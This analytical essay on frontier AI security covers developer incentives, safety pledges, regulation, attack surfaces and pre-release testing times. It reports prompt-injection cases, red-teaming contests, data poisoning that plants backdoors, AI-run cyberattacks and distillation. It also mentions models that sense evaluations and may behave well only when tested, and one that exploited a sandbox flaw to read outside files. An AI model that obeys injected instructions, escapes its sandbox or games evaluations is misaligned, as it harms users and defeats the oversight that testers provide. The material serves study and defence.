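Companies can reasonably reply that customers leave insecure suppliers, insurers charge them more, courts make them pay damages and governments can take their products off the market. Each of these makes the company bear more of the loss. In the hospital example, the company would start spending once it bore more than a quarter of it.

This answer is weakest where it relies on customers. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models firms that protect their clients as well as themselves. In the model, clients can't see how much a firm spends on security. Firms may try to signal their spending, but they still underinvest. An AI developer's customers are in the same position, since they can judge a model's answers in an afternoon but can't inspect the controls on its weights. And the hospital may never have been a customer,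 in which case it can't respond by switching to another developer.

Lawsuits depend on someone tracing the harm to a developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares developers' practices, describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm. In those cases the family can find the conversation, but the victim of a break-in may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. An insurer would have similar trouble setting premiums.

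Governments have shown that they can impose serious penalties on developers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. But a government is also a customer, and it may want fewer restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. Other developers would conclude from these two episodes that Washington might penalize them for either weak or strong safeguards.

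### Pledges to pause

If markets don't reward caution enough, a company can try to bind itself in advance. That was much of the appeal of capability thresholds. Before facing the pressure of a particular launch, a developer would promise to stop if its model became dangerous and its protections weren't ready.

In the summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, checked how well companies were keeping such promises. It collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies across 37 indicators, partly through a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

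| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The grades cover safety broadly. The indicators include watermarking, user privacy and military use, and none explicitly covers the theft of model weights. The experts could also decide how much each piece of evidence counted, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. So the overall grade is a poor measure of security, and small differences between companies mean little.

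Future of Life Institute reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached dangerous levels of capability. Some of the four now make their restraint depend on competitors. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies had abandoned commitments to release systems only with adequate safety measures.

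OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 allows the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, the strictest security levels are recommendations to the whole industry rather than promises the company makes alone.

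The companies cite competition as their reason for continuing. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. Gan's model gives this some support. In it, when one developer adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule.

A clause about competitors gives a developer an argument for relaxing its misuse filters, but hardly any for relaxing its sandbox. If a rival already offers an equally capable model without filters, an attacker can use that one, so a careful developer's filters may prevent little harm. But a model that escapes its sandbox and breaks into another company's systems does the same damage however badly rivals contain their own models.

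Each developer also judges for itself whether a rival has fallen short, though it usually has little information about the rival's safeguards and a strong interest in the answer. If several developers have such clauses, one company's lapse could permit all the others to follow.

Companies may still pause work under weaker pledges. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work in 2026, which it said put it at a competitive disadvantage. But outsiders can't count on a company to pause again if it hasn't promised to. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also said that they would support a coordinated pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these offers require companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and that nobody has defined what would start or end the pause.

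### Rules that bind everyone

If all developers had to follow the same rule, none would need to fear moving first. OpenAI proposed such a rule on November 30, 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or how to pass.

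OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one test of whether a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to calculate and compare across models. But better prediction doesn't translate directly into skill at hacking, so two models with the same perplexity could need very different protection. Shared limits also have critics, and Fudenberg and Koh mention some who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies from newcomers.

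Some rules are already law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce severe risks and secure the models against theft, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets these requirements. OpenAI says its legal risk assessments cover released models and sometimes models in internal use that might get around human oversight. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who wants a single national standard, writes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that New York and Illinois have also advanced legislation on frontier safety.

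A law can correct the externality by setting a minimum level of security or by moving losses from the victims to the company. In the Bank of Canada paper, either is enough to end the underinvestment. The size of the penalty matters. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but in the hospital example, adding $1 million to the company's loss would still leave it with no reason to spend anything. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with Anthropic's expected 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion, that would be $135 million, which is more than the $90 million that outsiders lose in the example. Both laws punish broken rules rather than harm, so the strength of the threat depends on the regulator's ability to discover violations.

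The US federal government has relied on voluntary review. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported. Developers often give the center versions with reduced safeguards, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give US Govt Early Access*. This helps officials find out what a model could do if misused, but not whether the safeguards on the public version will work.

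On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards, and that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

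Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so in his model it doesn't slow the race. It could still improve security. Customers can't reward a developer for security they can't see, and an outside audit would let them see it if the auditor is independent and somebody publishes the results.

The federal approach has been weakest on publication. *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that the White House met the leading developers in August to agree on a voluntary framework for reviewing models before launch, but had no plans to release the details. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The secrecy also weakens the case for restraint at large companies, because a developer that can't tell how strictly officials review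 its rivals has little reason to assume those rivals will slow down if it does.

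## How does a more capable model give attackers more to work with?

Pledges, audits and laws on frontier models are all based on the assumption that a more capable model needs more protection. There are two reasons to believe this. First, tools, memory, web access and permission to work alone add to a model's attack surface, meaning the points at which an attacker can try to influence, misuse or steal the system. Second, as the model itself becomes more able, its misuse potential grows, because the same successful jailbreak gives an attacker more useful help.

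A model's attack surface and its misuse potential don't always grow together. A weak model connected to a company's payment system has a large attack surface but little misuse potential. A highly capable model that can only chat has high misuse potential and a small attack surface.

### Tools, memory and unattended work

To turn a chatbot without tools against its user, an attacker has to get the user to paste something in, and the worst result is a bad answer. An agent reads material that strangers wrote and can take actions, so an attacker can reach it without the user pasting anything in and can cause it to do something harmful.

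*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario that shows how a prompt injection can harm a user. The user asks an AI assistant to check the inbox for urgent messages. One message is a marketing email from an attacker, with an instruction to the assistant hidden in it. The assistant obeys, marking another email about a contract deadline as read and leaving it out of an otherwise normal summary, so the user misses the deadline.

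| Step | Ability that makes it possible | Without that ability |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's text reaches the model | Reading the inbox | The attacker must persuade the user to paste the text in |
| The model acts on the text | Following instructions in ordinary language | The text is only more material to summarise |
| The deadline email no longer shows as unread | Changing the inbox as well as reading it | The summary is wrong, but the user can still spot the email |
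| The user notices nothing | Taking several actions without supervision | The user sees the assistant touch the wrong email |

Memory and connections to other software can extend the damage from an attack. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions may save an attacker's instruction and follow it again in a later session. One that can send email may pass the instruction on to other people's assistants. Longer tasks also increase exposure, because an agent that reads 500 web pages gives attackers a hundred times as many openings as one that reads five.

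Removing any one of the four abilities would stop the attack, but each also makes the assistant useful. For example, an assistant that can't change the inbox can't file messages. The attack doesn't need a more capable model, and an older one with the same access might be just as easy to fool. The attack surface depends on what developers connect to a model, and they connect more to newer models because those models can make use of it.

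### Contests to break AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long public contest held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking 22 frontier models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the model was a shopping assistant for a 14-year-old, and the attacker had to get it to buy a gun. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 worked, and every model broke its rules repeatedly.

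Participants could attack an agent directly, by typing to it as a user, or indirectly, by prompt injection, which places instructions in material the agent reads. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. When the aim was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. The higher success rate of indirect attacks is what one would expect if added inputs are a large part of the problem, but the comparison isn't a clean experiment because participants chose their own targets and methods.

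The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. A single try got models to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. After ten tries, most models had failed in nearly all of them. More capable models were not reliably more resistant.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a follow-up contest with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. It covered only indirect attacks and had stricter criteria for success. In most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and also give a final answer that didn't reveal it. Of roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

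These rates can't be used to measure how much agents improved between the two contests, because the contests counted attempts and successes differently. In the later contest, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about twice as often when the model was operating a computer screen as when it was calling software tools (1.1% against 0.6% for Claude, and 16.2% against 8.9% for Gemini). Across all the models together, however, attacks succeeded more often against tool use, so more elaborate access isn't always more dangerous.

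Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. But a real attacker needs only one success, and even against Claude Opus 4.5 participants found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. The attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Developers have since released much stronger models than any in the contest, so its rates describe 2025 agents rather than current ones.

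Criminals have used the same approach in real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment. The environment had access to credentials, including the vendor's keys for paid use of several companies' models, and the instructions got it to hand them over. The attacker then switched to the stolen keys and attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released, and Anthropic says every attempt failed.

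### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also influence a model during training, because anyone can publish text that may end up in its training data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays dormant until a particular phrase appears.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which had made large models look fairly safe from data poisoning. They trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models got proportionally more text, and the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words).

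The number of poisoned documents an attacker needed stayed almost the same across dataset sizes. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the poisoned share of the data could fall to about a forty-third of what it had been. Under the old assumption, the attacker would have needed about 43 times as many documents. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

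The attacker's work therefore stays the same while the target becomes more valuable, and the developer has to find the same few documents in a much larger dataset. Frontier models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and the pattern may not hold at that size. The planted documents must also survive the developer's data cleaning, and the backdoor must survive later training and testing. Still, developers can no longer count on the volume of training data to dilute the poisoned documents.

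### More harm from each jailbreak

Better safeguards don't necessarily mean less harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people try to misuse a model 10,000 times. Its developer then replaces it with one that has much better safeguards but is also much more capable.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 10%, or 1,000 | 2%, or 200 |
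| Harmful tasks the model can complete | 1% | 10% |
| Successful harms | 10 | 20 |

The developer could truthfully announce that it had cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed by 80%, even though harms doubled from 10 to 20. Harms rose because the model became ten times as capable while its safeguards became only five times as effective. To keep harms at 10, the developer would have had to let through only 1% of attempts.

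Capability can grow abruptly. In capture-the-flag challenges, the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on these challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If success in real attacks had risen at the same rate, safeguards would have had to become almost three times as good within three months to keep pace. Real attacks may well not have improved that much, since an exercise has a known solution and nobody defending the system.

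The example holds the number of attempts fixed, but a more useful model should attract more of them. *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, published in The National CIO Review, reports Google findings that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, which suggests growing demand. If the newer model drew 20,000 attempts instead of 10,000, successful harms would rise to 40.

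The calculation can also overstate the danger because it treats every request as equally likely to get through, whereas developers aim their strictest filters at the worst requests. If the 200 successful jailbreaks mostly concerned minor fraud, and the filters caught nearly every request about breaking into hospitals, the newer model might do less damage than the older one despite the higher count. A jailbreak rate averaged over all harmful requests can't show which kinds got through.

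### What outsiders have done with frontier models

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that attackers had used Claude to run much of a spying operation. According to MSSP Alert's summary of the findings in *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, a Chinese-backed group tried to break into about 30 organisations, and AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at four to six decision points in each attempt. According to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025), the targets included government agencies, large technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and the attackers breached only a small number.

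The percentage is the weakest part of this account. Anthropic could see what Claude did but much less of what the attackers did elsewhere, so it couldn't easily measure the total work behind the figure of 80% or 90%. The figure also depends on what is counted. If an agent runs a thousand routine checks on a network while a person decides which network to attack, the agent has taken nearly all the actions but perhaps done little of the difficult thinking. A few breaches among 30 targets can't show how much the AI helped, because nobody knows how many the same group would have managed without it. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and its security team alert, although admitting that its product helped spies could hurt its reputation.

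The company's September 2026 report is more detailed and includes domain names and network addresses that other defenders can check. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AI carried out or directed the work in most of the hacking cases, while people chose targets and reviewed what the agents stole. Anthropic judges the advantage to attackers by speed, scale and depth, and the cases illustrate each:

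- **Speed.** A criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
- **Scale.** Another affiliate of the group collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.
- **Depth.** A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates ran a research programme that continued while its owners were away. One of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

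In a Russian espionage operation described in the same report, AI agents working unattended checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. When one had, the agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders used to gain time by learning to recognise an attacker's tools, and this kind of automation shortens that time.

Some misuse needs no jailbreak in the usual sense. One company ran a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and revealed neither the deception nor the charges to the apps' users, so a filter that examines one exchange at a time has little to catch. The operators exploited conversational ability, which developers improve for all users.

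Anthropic found none of the malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and credits their stricter safeguards. This suggests that the most capable models don't necessarily attract the most misuse. The evidence is limited because the public had access to Fable for only part of the period and never had general access to Mythos, and because Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

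Google's findings are similar to Anthropic's. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Google's analysts identified, for the first time, a criminal group using a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped to develop. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that in November they described an intrusion in which no person took part at any stage. The attackers' system watched for security patches to common software, worked out what flaw each patch had fixed, and then wrote and launched an attack on it. Stolen data suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

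Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with the other evidence, but AI may have played no part in some of these attacks, and one month of data is weak evidence of a trend.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A competitor can take much of what makes a model valuable without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely and legitimately do this with their own models. It becomes an attack when an outsider does it covertly, against the teacher's terms of use. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who tried to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal working a model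 does before it answers. They manipulated the model through its ordinary interface, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of such campaigns since February 2026 and gives counts for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
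| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, made through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported Anthropic's claims as accusations rather than established fact, which seems right because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The counts also don't measure how much capability those companies gained from Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its answers, and that Z.ai used Claude partly to clean up training data it had already collected. In February, Google (2026) reported frequent extraction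 attempts by private companies all over the world, not only in China.

Distillation ties capability to security more directly than most attacks do, because a better model makes a better teacher. The student model also inherits abilities without the protections around them. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A developer may therefore filter every request about weapons and still lose the general reasoning that makes a model useful for weapons work. Stealing the weights would be worse, since the thief would get the whole model at once instead of paying to train an imperfect copy. But distillation requires only customer accounts, so the attacker doesn't have to break into a guarded system.

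Safeguards can push this activity elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up when the model's defences spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American developer's best model, specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. Fable's defences worked, but part of the benefit was lost once the copiers found an easier source.

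### Could attackers have done this with weaker tools?

Most of the methods in these reports, including phishing, stolen passwords and fake journalists, predate AI models. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, found attackers adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. Two months later, Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main source of new hacking risk was models' ability to work for long periods, but that any defended environment would catch the resulting brute-force attacks "pretty easily" (*New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*).

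Propaganda still fits this description well. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a fake research centre. Most of that operation would remain without ChatGPT. The operators used it mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know who they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

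By 2026, AI agents used in hacking were choosing their next steps, repairing their own tools and working through dozens of victims. Each step was familiar, but this was a new way of organising the work. The supply of skilled people used to limit such campaigns. Anthropic judges that the cases it describes would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, yet one involved a single French-speaking activist who attacked political parties, media and think tanks. If software supplies the labour, familiar methods can do much more harm.

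The objection holds in the worked example only if attackers could have caused all twenty of the newer model's harms with older tools. If they could have caused eight that way, the older model added two harms and the newer one added twelve. Subtracting those eight makes the growth look steeper, from a doubling to a sixfold rise.

Threat reports can't show which of these is closer to the truth, because they have no comparison group. Anthropic says it picked its cases for being notable and novel rather than typical. A better test would give similar attackers the same tasks, with some using the newest model and others using last year's tools, and compare what they achieve.

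How much a frontier model adds also depends on which weaker tools it is compared with. The automated system that Google found combined frontier models with others that the attackers ran on their own machines, so cutting off the frontier models might have slowed it without stopping it. Otto reports that systems like this one give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. That supports Matin's point about defended environments, but it does little to help a school that has nobody monitoring its website.

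## How long do testers get before a release?

Developers can match safeguards to a model's abilities only if somebody discovers those abilities before attackers do. A developer's own staff do much of the testing, but they work for a company that wants to launch the model. Outside testers have less reason to be lenient. They include METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers; SecureBio, a biosecurity group; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Much of what they study, such as dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, counts as safety work, but the results also help determine how much security a model needs.

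### What developers have disclosed

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects in a table the testing windows that developers and testers have made public. The blogger did the research with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked the results, and advises readers to consult the original documents. The entries for Opus 4.6 agree with Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on that model's abilities and tests. The other entries depend on the blogger's quotations.

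| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time disclosed | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Various experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before launch | Whole red-teaming effort |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Various groups | "A number of weeks" | Access |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Various red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch | Whole red-teaming effort |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access until testing ended |
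| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | Most of the work |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute | Less than a week | Access |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days | Work |
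| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US center | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Access |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | Work |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US center | One week | Red-teaming window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Work |

The compilation ends in April 2026, and the later evidence is mostly about who did the testing. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said that Fable 5 had undergone external adversarial testing before its June launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An outside partner also tested Mythos 5.1, a later and more restricted model, and saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

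Many developers report outside testing without disclosing how long it lasted, so nobody can calculate an industry average from these entries. The typical testing period could be shorter than the table suggests if companies mostly publish the long ones, or longer if testers mostly publicise the ones they found too short. The table also omits how many people worked on each test and how much computing power they could use, and the version they tested may have differed from the one released to the public.

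### Access, work and the whole effort

A tester's access time starts when it first receives the model, while its working time includes only the days it spends running tests or analysing results. METR first received a version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the launch, but its evaluation took three weeks, and it shared preliminary results on August 1. A developer's red-teaming effort can last longer than any one tester's access or working time, because different people may join at different stages. GPT-4o's red-teamers worked on various versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, including several weeks after the launch, but each of them may have taken part only briefly.

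Comparing GPT-4's seven months with o1-preview's six days therefore exaggerates the decline, because the first figure covers everyone's work and the second covers one group's. Following one tester across one company's models is more informative. METR evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023 but then seemed to have no special access for a time, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch. Its time with OpenAI's models then rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, before falling to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models went from less than a week to eight days for Opus 4.5, then to three working days for the next model. The eight days started on a Thursday and included six weekdays, so the institute's working time fell by half.

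OpenAI said METR tested o3 for 15 days, while METR said the testing lasted three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, said they had been given "just days" to evaluate new models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the fullest second-hand account, adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 and discovered some of its concerning abilities only after two months. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless" and "a recipe for disaster". Testers also objected that some evaluations covered a less advanced version than the one OpenAI released.

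Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". Outsiders can't check this claim without knowing which problems the shorter tests missed.

METR had two to three weeks to test o3, so not every tester was limited to a few days. Some of GPT-4's abilities took testers two months to find, which is more worrying because a week of similar work would have missed them. However, testers in 2022 had few ready-made methods and would probably have worked faster with today's.

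Fifteen months later, testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) were still complaining that they got days instead of weeks. They also described obstacles that a longer window alone wouldn't remove. Several testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on requests. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and the model should attempt each one ten times. If four testers share a connection that allows 2,000 attempts a day, each gets 500, and the full test takes 20 days. A tester with only a week can give each task three or four attempts. Repeated attempts matter because a single try can miss a failure, as it often did when the organisers of the 2025 contest replayed the best attacks.

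Harder tests also cost more to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a version of a popular hacking test in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws, known as zero-days. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about zero-days for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. One frontier developer dismissed the concern, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

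### Opus 4.6 and the missing verdict

Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. Anthropic launched the model on February 5. In its preliminary tests, Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it thought somebody was testing it. This evaluation awareness undermines the result, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

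Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. In a summary it co-wrote for the system card, Apollo warned readers not to treat its testing as evidence "for or against the alignment" of the model. The developer relied on other evidence when it released the model.

Apollo did not reach an answer in the short time it had. The launch came twelve days after Apollo first got access, and according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter. But a month might not have been enough either, since nobody yet has a reliable way to test a model that can tell when it is being tested.

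The UK institute used its three working days to look for one kind of behaviour, sabotage of AI safety research, and found none. It also found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of its two predecessors. Yet when testers asked the model which of two conversations was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the predecessors. The institute warned that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and that these could miss sabotage that happens rarely.

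Anthropic's own staff also worked "under time pressure", using Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools that measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, but it considered the risk small for Opus 4.6.

One of the company's biology tests also shows how a time limit can affect the result. With a model's help, experts tried to write laboratory protocols for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted the critical failures in each.

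| Model | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |

Failures fell with each extra day, so the table doesn't show whether Opus 4.6 was less helpful than Opus 4.5 or its users just had less time. Anthropic acknowledged that the conditions may explain some of the difference. Anthropic would no longer have ruled out the more dangerous capability if the average had fallen below 1.8 failures. All three averages were far above that, so one more day probably wouldn't have changed its conclusion.

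Extra testing time may also add nothing if the model already gets near-perfect scores on the tests. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its existing hacking tests to track progress. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that capabilities were advancing much faster than Anthropic could maintain its formal testing procedures.

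### The EU's 20 business days

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, says in its standard that 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems.

The UK institute's three days with Opus 4.6 were 15% of the EU's figure of 20. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included six weekdays, or 30%, and METR's three weeks with GPT-5 came to about 75%. Among the releases in the table since August 2025, only GPT-5 could have reached 20 days, and only if measured by how long METR had access. METR received the model exactly 20 weekdays before the launch, but it is unclear whether METR kept access until then.

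The guideline has limited legal force. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*), but the Act doesn't set a number of days. The 20 days appear in an appendix to a code that companies sign voluntarily, and the words "appropriate for most" leave room for shorter tests.

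According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that they couldn't appoint a qualified evaluator. A company that releases a modest upgrade every few months might use the similarity exemption often. So a short outside test doesn't prove that a company broke the code, especially as its own staff may have tested the model for much longer.

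### Access by permission

Outside testers can rarely insist on more time, because most have no right to any. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short windows, limited access and expensive tests to this dependence. A tester who complains publicly about a week-long window may get no access next time, so testers have a reason to keep quiet, which makes the public record less reliable.

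Anthropic declined to let the UK government's institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had previously worked together, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Ticong cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute.

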